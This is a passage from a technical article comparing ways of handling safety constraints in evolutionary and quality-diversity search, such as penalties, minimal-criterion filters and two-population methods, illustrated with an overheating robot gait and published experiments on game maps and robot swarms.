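A fixed penalty also becomes harsher over time, because novelty scores in a region fall as the archive fills up. Deducting 0.1 from a score of 0.3 is moderate, but once typical scores have dropped to 0.05, the same deduction puts a typical unsafe solution below zero. Liapis and colleagues concluded that it is better not to compare feasible and infeasible solutions, and kept them in separate populations.

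### Adding novelty and fitness together

Another option is to bring a performance score back and add it to novelty. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, tested a weighted sum that Cuccu and Gomez had proposed:

score(x) = (1 − w) · fitness(x) + w · novelty(x)

One study simulated a group of robots that had to share a single charging station to stay alive. In each generation, it rescaled each term of the score so that the population's lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. It tested w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and used 0.75.

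When the behaviour descriptor contained only the number of survivors and their average energy, the weighted sum did about as well as pure novelty search. When it also included movement and distance from the station, pure novelty search explored new ways of moving that left most of the robots dead. The weighted sum reached significantly higher fitness over 30 runs and still found the same broad range of behaviours. With this larger descriptor, a fitness threshold that rose during the run, a progressive form of minimal criterion, also beat pure novelty search.

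Fitness here measured survival and energy, and the experiment had no separate safety constraint. A team could add one by using the penalized score as the fitness term, but the rescaling would then limit the penalty's effect. With w = 0.75, fitness contributes at most 0.25 to the total, so no value of λ can lower a solution's total by more than that. An unsafe solution with the lowest fitness and the highest novelty in the population would score 0.75 and outrank a safe solution with the highest fitness and a novelty of 0.6, which would score 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70.

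A large λ also shrinks the differences between safe solutions when scores are rescaled. If three solutions have penalized scores of 10, 8 and −2,990, rescaling turns them into 1, 0.9993 and 0. The two safe solutions then have nearly the same fitness, so the choice between them depends mostly on novelty. Applying the penalty after rescaling avoids both problems, but then λ needs tuning against w as well.

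### Learning the weight during the search

Reinforcement learning offers a way to adjust λ automatically. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the constraint is broken and falls while it is met. A simple update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average violation − allowed violation))

where η sets the size of each step. If λ is 2, η is 0.1, the average violation is 3 and the allowed violation is zero, the new weight is 2.3. The idea resembles Bean and Hadj-Alouane's adaptive penalty, except that the adjustment depends on the size of the violation.

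*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee strict compliance until training has converged. The survey contrasts it with Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method that calculates each update so that the controller can exceed the limit only by a small, bounded amount. There is no such bound on how far a random mutation can push a controller over the limit.

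Before convergence, λ tends to oscillate. It rises only after violations occur, often overshoots, and then falls until violations return. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that these swings cause some methods to repeatedly sample controllers with high rewards and high risk. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted λ with a control engineering technique that compensates for disturbances. This cut safety violations by up to 74%, but it does not guarantee safety.

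Oscillation in λ is likely to be worse for an archive than for a single controller. If a controller becomes unsafe while λ is low, further training can correct it. But MAP-Elites stores the unsafe solutions it admits then, and they can keep producing offspring after λ rises again.

Stored scores may also be out of date. Suppose the overheating gait enters when λ is 0.01, with a penalized score of 1.2 − 0.12 = 1.08. Later λ rises to 0.05 and a safe gait at 1.0 m/s reaches the same cell. The safe gait loses to the stored 1.08, although the overheating gait would now score only 0.6. The archive therefore needs to store the original score and the violation separately and recalculate the penalty at each contest. The same applies to any dynamic or adaptive penalty.

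Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025), in *Dual-Force*, used learned weights to train a varied set of skills for Solo12, a four-legged robot, in simulation. The method belongs to reinforcement learning and learns from recorded data, so it has no parents or offspring. Its constraint isn't about safety either. Each skill has to visit roughly the same states as an expert demonstrator, such as the same body positions and speeds. The reward for a skill is

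(1 − s) · diversity + s · imitation

where s is a learned weight between 0 and 1. When a skill strays too far from the expert, s rises and imitation counts for more. When the skill complies, s falls and the skill has more freedom to differ from the others. In the walking task, the robot learned to walk with its body low, at middle height and high, although the expert had shown only the middle height.

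Kolev and colleagues say that skills may temporarily imitate the expert less closely during training as they become more diverse, and that the updates "typically" restore the imitation. Dual-Force can recall every skill from training, including those from periods of poor compliance, so the team filtered the skills afterward and reported those that earned at least half the expert's return. That filter measures performance, so it doesn't establish that each reported skill met the imitation constraint. URSA, the method Grillotti and colleagues used for their walking robot, also relies on learned multipliers.

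A learned weight λ would not fix the empty-cell problem in MAP-Elites. Suppose the update uses the average violation across an archive of 13,000 gaits, and 130 of them overheat by 12 °C. The average violation is then 0.12 °C. If the team allows an average of 0.5 °C, the constraint counts as met, and λ falls towards zero while all 130 continue to breed. If the team allows no violation, λ rises as long as any unsafe elite remains. If no safe gait ever reaches that elite's cell, the elite stays there and λ keeps rising until the run ends.

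## What happens when unsafe solutions are barred from reproducing?

A ban on unsafe parents stops unsafe elites from reproducing, whatever their scores. A penalty of any size would still let an unsafe elite reproduce if no safe solution reached its cell. If the initial solutions are safe and the safety test is perfect, the ban also guarantees that every solution's ancestors are safe. However, the search can no longer pass through unsafe solutions to reach safe ones.

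### Minimal criteria novelty search

Lehman and Stanley developed such a ban for novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). In nature, an organism only has to survive and reproduce, not achieve a high score, so they proposed viewing evolution as a search for many different ways of meeting the same minimal criteria.

The minimal criterion was also meant to help novelty search when most possible behaviours are useless. In a maze without outer walls, for example, a robot can keep producing new behaviour by wandering outside in new directions without ever reaching the exit. A criterion such as "stay inside the maze" rules this out.

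In each generation, minimal criteria novelty search does the following:

1. Run each solution and check whether it meets the criterion.
2. If it passes, calculate its novelty score in the usual way.
3. If it fails, set its novelty score to zero and replace its recorded behaviour with a dummy value.
4. Choose parents from the solutions that passed, favouring high novelty. Let failing solutions breed only if no solution in the population passed.

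If the dummy value lies far from all real behaviours, unsafe neighbours no longer lower a safe solution's novelty score, so the search still rewards a version of the overheating gait that stays cool.

In Lehman and Stanley's two maze navigation experiments, the method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search. Gomes and colleagues mention that Kirkpatrick found a similar result in 2012 on a different task.

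Barring some solutions from reproducing can therefore help a search, but these mazes were well suited to such a ban. Liapis and colleagues note that the mazes had no exterior walls and that plain novelty search explored areas outside, which led the robot away from the exit. The ban removed solutions that were unlikely to have useful descendants. An overheating gait may be a few mutations away from an excellent safe one, so a ban based on safety could hinder the search more.

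Infeasible solutions can also do harm, as *RDEx-CASK* (2026) found with an optimizer that isn't a quality-diversity algorithm. The optimizer builds new solutions partly from the differences between existing ones, some of which come from an archive of up to 50 displaced parents. An early version archived every displaced parent. Most parents displaced in the early phase were infeasible, and they pulled new solutions away from the feasible region. The optimizer then failed completely on one benchmark problem and did much worse on another. The final version archives a parent only if its violation is within the current tolerance.

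### Before the first solution passes

If every solution in the first population fails the safety constraints, they all get a novelty score of zero. The search is then random until a solution passes, as it is with a death penalty.

Suppose the search breeds from unsafe gaits for twenty generations before one gait passes the safety test. That gait then becomes the only permitted parent, so everything the search produces afterwards descends from it and its unsafe ancestors. No solution in the run has an entirely safe ancestry, even though every later parent passes the test.

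Lehman and Stanley suggested starting from a seed, a solution already known to pass, when random ones are unlikely to. Liapis and colleagues showed the need for this when they evolved large game maps, of which about one random map in 100,000 was playable. Minimal criteria novelty search found a playable map in only 7 of 50 runs with crossover, although it succeeded in all 50 with mutation alone.

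If a seed came from an earlier search that bred from unsafe solutions, its descendants have safe ancestry only as far back as the seed. A gait that an engineer wrote by hand doesn't have this problem, and neither does a randomly generated gait that happens to pass the safety check.

The seed must also tolerate mutation. Lehman and Stanley warned that under a very strict criterion, most mutations of a passing solution may fail, which wastes evaluations. More seriously, the run can lose its safe ancestry in the first generation. Suppose 1% of a seed's offspring pass and the search replaces its whole population with 100 offspring. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and step 4 would then let failing solutions breed again. Removing step 4's exception prevents this, provided the search keeps the seed as a parent until one of its offspring passes.

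The choice of seed made a large difference in Liapis and colleagues' experiments. Without seeds, mutation-only runs on large maps ended with about 32 playable maps in a population of 100. Runs that started with one hand-made map ended with about 27, probably because the map was already crowded and mutations easily blocked its paths. Runs that started with a full population of open maps with no impassable tiles ended with about 72.

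### The same ban in MAP-Elites

In MAP-Elites every parent comes from the archive, so it is enough to control admission. Step 4 of the loop becomes:

- If the offspring's constraint violation is above zero, discard it.
- Otherwise, store it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant.

The solution from the previous section with a score of 10 and a violation of 3 no longer enters the empty cell. The safe solution with a score of 3 arrives next and fills it. This method uses no penalty weight, and the size of the violation makes no difference.

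The initial solutions have to pass the same check. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to evolve training questions for a language model, fills its archive with seed items before mutating any. If a search starts from random solutions instead, all of them may fail the check, leaving no parents in the archive. If a fraction q of random solutions is safe, finding the first safe one takes 1/q trials on average. When q is one in 100,000, that means 100,000 trials, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

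A team could instead store unsafe elites and skip them when choosing parents, but this wastes cells. The overheating gait at 1.2 m/s would keep its cell even if the search found a safe gait at 1.0 m/s, and that cell would supply no parents until the search found a safe gait faster than 1.2 m/s. A team that wants a record of what unsafe gaits can do should keep it in a second grid that doesn't compete with the first.

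Some constraints depend only on how a solution is built, so a filter can apply them before the solution runs. The evolutionary algorithm in *A molecule perturbation software library and its application to study the effects of molecular design constraints* (2023) checks each molecule right after mutating it and discards any that break the constraints. The overheating gait would pass this kind of check because its parameters don't directly show how hot the motors will get.

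Work on evolving language models also uses filters of this kind. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) creates new models by merging existing ones and eliminates any that produce incoherent text. Without the filter, such a model could get credit when its random characters happened to match a correct answer.

### Why safe seeds lead to safe ancestry

The guarantee for MAP-Elites rests on three assumptions:

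1. Every seed is safe.
2. Every solution that passes the test is safe.
3. The search stores only solutions that pass, and takes every parent from the archive. With crossover, this applies to both parents.

Every solution the archive ever stores is safe and has only safe ancestors. This follows by induction on the order in which solutions enter.

The seeds are safe by assumption 1, and they have no ancestors within the run. Suppose the claim holds for the first n solutions stored, and consider the next one. By assumption 3, its parents are among those n solutions, including any that have since lost their cells. The claim already covers its parents and their ancestors, so all its ancestors are safe. The new solution has also passed the test, so it is safe by assumption 2. The claim therefore holds for n + 1 solutions and, by induction, for any number.

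The proof doesn't depend on how large the mutations are, how the search divides behaviour into niches or how it chooses among stored parents. The proof still holds if the test rejects safe solutions, because such mistakes shrink the archive but can't add an unsafe ancestor to it.

Assumption 2 is the one that usually fails in practice, since a short trial can miss a slow hazard such as overheating. If the seeds were also tested, Assumptions 1 and 3 still give a weaker guarantee that every ancestor passed the same test. How much safety this guarantees depends on how well the test detects hazards.

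A team can protect assumption 2 by making the test stricter. If its estimate of a motor's final temperature may be up to 10 °C too low, it can require an estimate below 76 °C instead of 86 °C. Then no gait that passes will overheat, but the test will also reject safe gaits that settle between 76 °C and 86 °C.

### What a strict criterion costs

Liapis and colleagues warn that even an accurate filter may trap the search in a small, isolated region of feasible solutions.

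Suppose gaits stay cool at low and high stride frequencies but overheat in between, and mutation changes the frequency by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If the unsafe gap is 3σ wide, about one mutation in 740 takes a gait from the edge of the gap to the other side. If the gap is 5σ wide, a crossing takes about 3.5 million mutations on average. The long-lived elite in section one had about 77 offspring in a million draws. At the edge of the narrower gap, it would have about a 10% chance of producing an offspring directly on the far side, compared with practically no chance at the edge of the wider one.

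Without the filter, a lineage could cross the wider gap in several ordinary steps through unsafe gaits. The filter means a single mutation has to cross the whole gap, but this only needs to happen once, because the first safe gait on the far side becomes a parent. Occasional large mutations make such a jump more likely. If the team already knows a safe high-frequency gait, adding it as a second seed is better still.

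*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) directly tests the effect of strictness in Chromaria, a simulated world where colourful creatures reproduce only if they find a suitable place and plant themselves there. A creature's colours must match the ground's closely enough, and once it plants itself, its body becomes part of the ground for others. There is no score, and every creature that plants itself successfully gets to reproduce.

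All 50 runs began with the same seed creature, found by a preliminary search, and lasted 350,000 reproductions. Soros and colleagues divided the possible colour mixtures into 216 bins and counted how many the parents filled during a run. They also sampled the parents every 250 reproductions and counted how many separate groups of neighbouring bins those parents filled.

| Required colour match | Runs | Bins filled, out of 216 | Average number of groups |
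| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| Moderate, 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| Forgiving, 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

Under the strict criterion, the creatures stayed close to the magenta and blue of the seed. Under the moderate criterion, the parents at any one time were almost as uniform, but over the run they moved through more than three times as many bins. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviours.

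With no criterion for reproducing, the creatures filled every bin at first and then stagnated. Even creatures that never planted could reproduce, so the population lost the ability to plant, and eventually the world stopped changing.

*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) also links continued evolution to an explicit condition for reproducing. Predators had to catch prey before they could breed. However, the prey did not age, and the experiment could not separate the effect of this from the effect of the breeding condition.

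The stagnation result doesn't show that MAP-Elites needs a safety criterion. Chromaria had no other form of selection, whereas MAP-Elites always selects for score within each cell. If the team removed the temperature limit, the search would still produce gaits that can walk.

The narrowing under a strict criterion is more relevant, although Chromaria probably exaggerates it, because a creature there has to match ground that its relatives have coloured. The strict criterion therefore directly rewards resemblance to them. A temperature limit doesn't require gaits to resemble each other, so how much it narrows the search depends on where the safe gaits lie and how easily mutation moves between them.

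The pass rate is a poor measure of how much the filter restricts the search. At all three levels of strictness, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled during the run, because creatures that could plant had offspring that were better at it. Soros and colleagues point out that a criterion can be very strict even when many creatures satisfy it. If 95% of offspring pass late in a run, the filter may be lenient, or the archive may be full of cautious gaits close to the seed. A safety team could tell these apart by running the search without the filter in a simulator and comparing which cells contain safe gaits at the end.

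### A criterion that tightens during the run

A team without a safe seed may prefer to start with a loose criterion and tighten it gradually. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, describe a method called progressive minimal criteria novelty search, which sets a threshold on fitness. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, so that every solution passes. In generation g it becomes

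m(g) = m(g−1) + S · max(0, v(g) − m(g−1))

where v(g) is the fitness below which a chosen fraction P of the current population falls, and S controls how fast the threshold moves. Solutions at or above the threshold keep their novelty score, and the others get zero. The threshold can never fall.

In the charging-station experiment from the previous section, Gomes and colleagues set P to 0.5, which makes v(g) the median fitness, and S to 0.25. If the median stayed at 0.4, the threshold would rise from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.175 and 0.231, and approach 0.4.

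Results with this method have been mixed. In the 2014 paper, it beat fitness-based search, pure novelty search and a weighted sum of the two on two tasks with groups of robots. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) later compared the methods on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze, and found the progressive criterion "generally ineffective". It did better than plain novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but worse in the highly deceptive ones.

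In a deceptive maze, the route to the exit first leads away from it. A threshold based on distance to the exit therefore rejects robots that are on the right route. A safety limit could fail in the same way if the route to a good safe gait goes through gaits that overheat more.

To use the method for safety, the team would replace the fitness threshold with a limit on the constraint violation and lower it over time. Suppose the limit starts at 60 °C above the safe temperature. If at least half the population is already safe, the median violation is zero, and with S = 0.25 the limit falls to 45, 33.8, 25.3, 19.0, 14.2 and 10.7 °C. The overheating gait, with a violation of 12 °C, can breed until the sixth reduction. By then its descendants may have spread through the population, and those that run cool enough will stay.

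This formula also never brings the limit to zero. After 20 reductions it is still about 0.2 °C. If the median violation gets stuck at 5 °C, the limit can't fall below 5 °C, and gaits that overheat by that much can reproduce for the rest of the run. The team therefore needs to set a generation at which the limit becomes exactly zero, regardless of the population's violations.

Viability Evolution comes closer to this. *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition* (Maesani, Fernando and Floreano, 2014) describes an algorithm that starts with limits wide enough to include the whole initial population, then tightens them in steps. Each step eliminates at least a set fraction of the solutions, and the survivors produce enough new solutions to replace those lost before the limits tighten again. The algorithm stops when the limits reach their targets, in which case every solution in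 the final population complies, or when it runs out of evaluations.

The algorithm also gives each initial solution a family number, which its descendants inherit, so that large families don't take over. This number identifies the founder of a solution's family but doesn't show whether the ancestors in between met the final limits.

*Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018) notes that several older methods that shrink their tolerance for violations over time work on much the same principle. They would follow it fully if they discarded every solution outside the current tolerance.

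Some systems can also relax the criterion. *Genesis* (2026), a platform for studying evolution without fitness scores, adjusts the strength of its constraints to keep 70–90% of the population viable. That may be a sensible way to keep evolution going, but a temperature limit that rises whenever too many gaits fail would no longer protect the motors.

Other criteria depend on a second population that evolves at the same time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an earlier method in which a maze-solving robot may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. A safety team could evolve test conditions alongside its gaits in this way, but a gait that qualified on an easy early test might fail all the later ones.

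Any criterion that starts loose breaks the proof's second assumption, because a solution that passes an early version may be unsafe. Tightening the limit later stops such solutions from breeding but leaves their earlier offspring in place. MAP-Elites doesn't normally re-examine stored elites, so even to stop them from breeding, the team has to check every elite's stored violation each time the limit falls and remove any elite whose violation exceeds the new limit.

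A tightening limit is more useful for finding seeds. The team can run the progressive search in a simulator, pick a few dozen safe gaits from the result and start a new run from them with the limit fixed at zero. Some of these seeds will have unsafe ancestors, so each is worth testing on the full twenty-minute walk before it reproduces. Testing a few dozen seeds takes far less time than testing every elite in an archive of 13,000, and a hidden hazard in a seed could spread to more of the new archive than one that appears later.

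## What is gained by breeding unsafe solutions separately?

A filter discards every unsafe solution, including any that could lead to a good safe one. Two-population methods keep unsafe solutions and breed from them, but store them apart from the safe ones. An overheating gait then can't replace a safe one, and its descendants may include safe gaits that a search with a filter can't reach. In one experiment with game maps, a two-population method found usable maps in every run, while a filter found them in only a few. The drawback is that safe solutions can have unsafe ancestors, because these methods work by breeding from unsafe solutions.

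### Two populations that exchange offspring

The original method is FI-2Pop, the genetic algorithm by Kimbrough and colleagues whose test run appeared in section two. It keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations, breeding the feasible ones for score and the infeasible ones for compliance, and puts each offspring in the population it qualifies for. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, explain that when a population exceeds its size limit, the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring feasible solutions or the least compliant infeasible ones.

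The algorithm never compares a feasible solution with an infeasible one, so it needs no penalty weight. The two groups don't mate either, and Kimbrough and colleagues describe the interbreeding as completely indirect because features pass between the populations only when an offspring migrates. Kramer and Schwefel's Two Sexes strategy instead makes every feasible parent mate with an infeasible one.

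The overheating gait would enter the infeasible population with a violation of 12 °C. Its speed of 1.2 m/s is ignored there, and a gait that settles at 90 °C is a better parent. After some generations, a descendant may settle at 85 °C and migrate to the feasible population, where speed matters. If a fast safe gait has a child that overheats slightly, the child moves to the infeasible population, and its own children may return to the feasible one.

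Ranking infeasible gaits without regard to speed is wasteful if it puts a slow gait that barely overheats above a fast one with better prospects. Gallotta and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing infeasible parents for the quality of their feasible children. Their algorithm records how often each infeasible parent has a feasible child and how well those children score, then trains a neural network to predict this value for other infeasible solutions. They tested it on video game spaceships, which must contain all required parts without overlaps. The best ship in each run scored 2.97 on average over 20 runs, against 2.89 for the standard method. The change made almost no difference inside MAP-Elites with randomly chosen cells.

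This way of choosing parents has a safety drawback. If the five-second trial fails to detect overheating in some of a gait's fast children, the algorithm counts them as fast and feasible, which raises the parent's value. The network would therefore favour parents whose overheating children pass the trial.

Researchers still use infeasible solutions near the constraint boundary. The method in *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) archives infeasible solutions that do better on the objectives than its main population. If there are too many, it keeps those closest to the boundary.

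### Two forms of novelty search

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, adapted the idea to novelty search in two ways. Both reward feasible solutions for novelty, but they treat infeasible ones differently:

- **Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS)** breeds infeasible solutions for a smaller constraint violation.
- **Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS)** breeds infeasible solutions for novelty as well, with a second novelty archive that holds only infeasible solutions.

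In both methods, a feasible solution's novelty score depends only on feasible neighbours. An unsafe gait therefore can't make a similar safe gait look less novel, and the team doesn't have to decide how to penalize novelty.

The difference between the two methods matters most when an unsafe gap separates two safe regions. In the previous section's example, gaits stay cool at low and high stride frequencies but overheat in between. Suppose they overheat most in the middle of the gap. FINS favours gaits that overheat least, so it draws a population near the low edge back towards low frequencies. It will reach the high-frequency side only if some gaits are already past the middle. FI2NS rewards overheating gaits for differing from one another, so they spread through the gap and may reach the other side, but they may also spread into regions where nothing is safe.

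Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Archive Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that a gap in the feasible region can block a search that puts feasibility first. They ran two such algorithms on a problem where an infeasible band cuts through the feasible region and the violation grows towards the middle of the band. After 1,000 generations, both were still stuck at the band's outer edge. Li and colleagues' own algorithm has a second archive that ignores feasibility, and it takes parents from both archives.

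FINS and FI2NS also need a rule for how many offspring each population produces. In FI-2Pop, each population produces as many offspring as it has members. If there are 10 feasible solutions and 90 infeasible ones, only 10 of the next 100 offspring have feasible parents. Liapis and colleagues added an offspring boost, which gives the feasible population at least half of all offspring whenever it is the smaller one. Here, the feasible solutions would produce 50 offspring.

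The boost made a large difference in their later experiments on game maps. On the largest maps, with mutation only, it raised the final number of playable maps in a population of 100 from 2.8 to 16.1 for FINS and from 1.2 to 15.2 for FI2NS. The boost produced more playable maps in all 12 comparisons and significantly more varied ones in 10. Feasible parents are more likely to have feasible offspring, so both methods benefited from breeding fewer infeasible solutions than plain FI-2Pop would.

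### Two archives in MAP-Elites

In 2022, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments*, combined FI-2Pop with MAP-Elites. Their algorithm, FI-MAP-Elites, has one grid for feasible elites and another for infeasible ones. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick the feasible or the infeasible archive, alternating between them when neither is empty.
2. Choose a random elite from that archive and mutate a copy.
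3. If the offspring is feasible, place it in the feasible archive, where the higher score wins a contested cell.
4. If it is infeasible, place it in the infeasible archive, where the solution closer to compliance wins.

In the example from section three, an unsafe solution with a score of 10 and a violation of 3 reached an empty cell before a safe solution with a score of 3. With separate archives, both solutions are stored. A cell that no safe solution reaches stays empty in the feasible archive, so coverage no longer counts unsafe solutions.

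FI-MAP-Elites grew out of Constrained MAP-Elites (2018), which keeps a feasible and an infeasible population inside every cell. FI-MAP-Elites gives each population its own grid, so the two grids can have different behaviour dimensions or different numbers of cells. For example, a team could sort a robot's safe gaits by leg contact and its unsafe gaits by which motor overheats.

Alternating between archives gives unsafe elites half of all draws, however few there are. Suppose the feasible archive holds 13,000 gaits and the infeasible archive holds 130. Each unsafe gait is then chosen 100 times as often as each safe one, whereas plain MAP-Elites would choose them equally often. A team could reduce this imbalance by drawing from the infeasible archive only once in every ten steps.

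Sfikas and colleagues tested the algorithm on room layouts for games, with 34 specifications of which rooms must connect. They built the layouts on square, hexagonal and irregular grids, and ran each combination ten times with 524,288 evaluations per run. Only 12% of runs on the irregular grid had a valid layout among the first 100, compared with at least 75% on the other two. Even so, valid layouts eventually filled 53% of the archive on the irregular grid, against 38% on the square grid and 37% on the hexagonal one.

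In a second test, *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues, 2023) applied a physical constraint to thin concrete roofs, which were supposed to move by no more than 5 cm under simulated load. In the simplest case, feasible designs filled 94.3% of the cells, compared with 0.6% for a standard optimizer that searches for a single best design. About half of the designs in the two archives exceeded the limit.

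Neither test compared FI-MAP-Elites with a MAP-Elites search that discards infeasible solutions. The room layout test included no other algorithm, and the roof test compared it with an optimizer that doesn't search for varied designs. The results show that the method works on constrained problems, but not how much breeding infeasible solutions contributes to its success.

### What the user sees

The difference between delivering unsafe solutions and breeding from them is especially clear when the search is interactive. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) let a user steer the search for apartment floor plans. The user sees four plans from a small window of the grid and picks a favourite. The algorithm centres the window on that plan, breeds from elites inside the window for a while, and then shows four more.

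The user sees only plans from the feasible archive, but the parents alternate between feasible and infeasible elites in the window, so half of all breeding uses plans the user would never see. This is harmless for floor plans. If a team evolved gaits this way, though, someone who saw only safe gaits might wrongly assume that their ancestors were safe too.

### Constraint violations as map axes

Fioravanzo and Iacca's map from section three, which uses violations as its axes, is an alternative to a second archive. It keeps the best-scoring solution at each level of violation. For gaits, it would keep the fastest gait at each level of overheating, whereas FI-MAP-Elites would keep the gait that overheats least for each pattern of leg contacts.

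Breeding unsafe solutions separately preserves fast unsafe gaits as parents, but it doesn't push them towards meeting the safety constraints. On the 10-variable versions of the 18 benchmark problems, with small mutations and no crossover, the method found a feasible solution in all 25 runs on five problems, in some runs on another five, and never on the remaining eight. Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest it may spend too many evaluations in the infeasible region, and they propose adding a constraint tolerance that shrinks during the run.

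Only one cell of their map is free of violations, so a team that wants many safe gaits could instead add violation as another axis alongside leg contact. If that axis had two levels, zero and above zero, the map would have the same cells as FI-MAP-Elites with matching grids. With five levels, a full map would have four unsafe elites for every safe one, so uniform parent selection would choose an unsafe parent 80% of the time.

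### A direct comparison on game maps

In their 2015 paper, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius compared two-population methods with a filter, minimal criteria novelty search. Each method had to produce varied strategy game maps made of passable tiles, impassable tiles, player bases and resources. A map was playable if every base had a path to every other base and to every resource.

FINS needs a measure of how far a map is from being playable. With B bases and R resources, Liapis and colleagues used

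v = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R · B)

where u_b is the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and u_r is the number of base–resource pairs with no path. Take a map with two bases and four resources. If walls enclose one resource, two of the eight base–resource pairs have no path, and v = 2/8 = 0.25. If a wall splits the map in half, with a base and two resources on each side, v = 1/2 + 4/8 = 1. FINS therefore prefers the first map as a parent.

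The maps came in three sizes. Out of a million random maps, about 30,000 small ones were playable, but only 852 medium ones and 10 large ones. Each setting was run 50 times, with 100 maps in total and 100 generations per run. In the crossover runs, offspring combined parts of two maps and had only a 1% chance of mutation. In the mutation-only runs, each offspring was a copy of one parent with 5–20% of its tiles changed.

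The table shows how many of the 50 runs found a playable map, followed by the diversity of the playable maps at the end of each run. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two maps.

| Maps | Filter | FINS | FI2NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, crossover | 50 runs, 0.402 | 50 runs, 0.467 | 50 runs, 0.523 |
| Medium, crossover | 43 runs, 0.299 | 50 runs, 0.418 | 50 runs, 0.481 |
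| Large, crossover | 7 runs, 0.176 | 50 runs, 0.361 | 30 runs, 0.293 |
| Small, mutation only | 50 runs, 0.577 | 50 runs, 0.603 | 50 runs, 0.607 |
| Medium, mutation only | 50 runs, 0.567 | 50 runs, 0.577 | 50 runs, 0.572 |
| Large, mutation only | 50 runs, 0.540 | 50 runs, 0.544 | 50 runs, 0.523 |

With crossover, the two-population methods had a clear advantage. FINS found a large playable map in every run, by generation 9 on average. The filter searches at random until it finds a playable map, so its 7 successful runs took until generation 43 on average.

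With mutation only, the advantage almost disappeared. FINS still found its first large playable map sooner, at about generation 6 instead of generation 20, but the final diversity was 0.544 against 0.540. One likely reason is that these mutations were large. A single mutation could open a blocked path or redraw much of a map, so a lineage did not have to pass through as many unplayable maps to reach a different playable one.

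The filter always ended with more playable maps, because it didn't set aside half its offspring for infeasible parents. On large maps with crossover, its seven successful runs ended with about 86 playable maps out of 100, compared with 49 for FINS, but the filter's maps were more alike.

Plain novelty search, which kept everything in one population and ignored playability, did worst on the large maps. With crossover, it found playable maps in 34 runs but usually lost them, ending with an average of 0.1 playable maps. Keeping infeasible solutions as parents is therefore not enough, because the search also has to protect the feasible ones.

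The 2013 paper points out that the diversity measure can treat a map and its mirror image as very different because many of their tiles differ, even though they play identically. The measure also favours mutation, which changes tiles directly. The maps had no quality score, so the comparison can't show whether infeasible ancestors lead to better solutions or only to more varied ones.

### Small populations and seeded starts

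Splitting a population in two leaves fewer solutions in each group. In the mutation-only runs on large maps, FINS had about 16 playable maps out of 100. At the same rate, a population of 20 would contain only three, which is too few for novelty search to work well. Liapis and colleagues found that the filter produced significantly more diverse maps than the other methods in mutation-only runs with populations of 20.

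FINS and FI2NS were each compared with the filter 42 times across all settings. In the 30 comparisons with populations of at least 100, FINS was significantly more diverse than the filter in 27 and FI2NS in 25. In the 12 with populations of 20 or 50, FINS was more diverse in one and FI2NS in three. The results for small populations matter for real robots, where a team may be able to test only a few gaits per generation. But a small population also makes it harder for a filter to find a first feasible solution. With a population of 20 large maps and crossover, the filter found a playable map in only one run.

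A seeded start removes that problem, so it helps show what else infeasible parents contribute. The table gives the final diversity on large maps, including runs seeded, as in the previous section, with either one hand-made map or a full population of playable maps.

| Large maps | Filter | FINS | FI2NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossover, random start | 0.176 | 0.361 | 0.293 |
| Crossover, one playable map | 0.274 | 0.360 | 0.431 |
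| Crossover, all playable | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.391 |
| Mutation only, random start | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.523 |
| Mutation only, one playable map | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.467 |
| Mutation only, all playable | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.496 |

With crossover, starting from one playable map raised the filter's diversity from 0.176 to 0.274. FINS didn't benefit, since it already found playable maps early. About half of FINS's original advantage over the filter therefore came from the filter being slow to find a playable map. FI2NS benefited most and overtook FINS, because it no longer had to search through unplayable maps to find its first playable one.

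The filter still produced less diverse maps when every run began with playable maps, so infeasible parents seem to contribute some variety. When runs used only mutation, the filter did slightly better after either kind of seeded start. A team that has safe seeds and uses large mutations may gain little from breeding unsafe solutions.

### A filter still produces unsafe offspring

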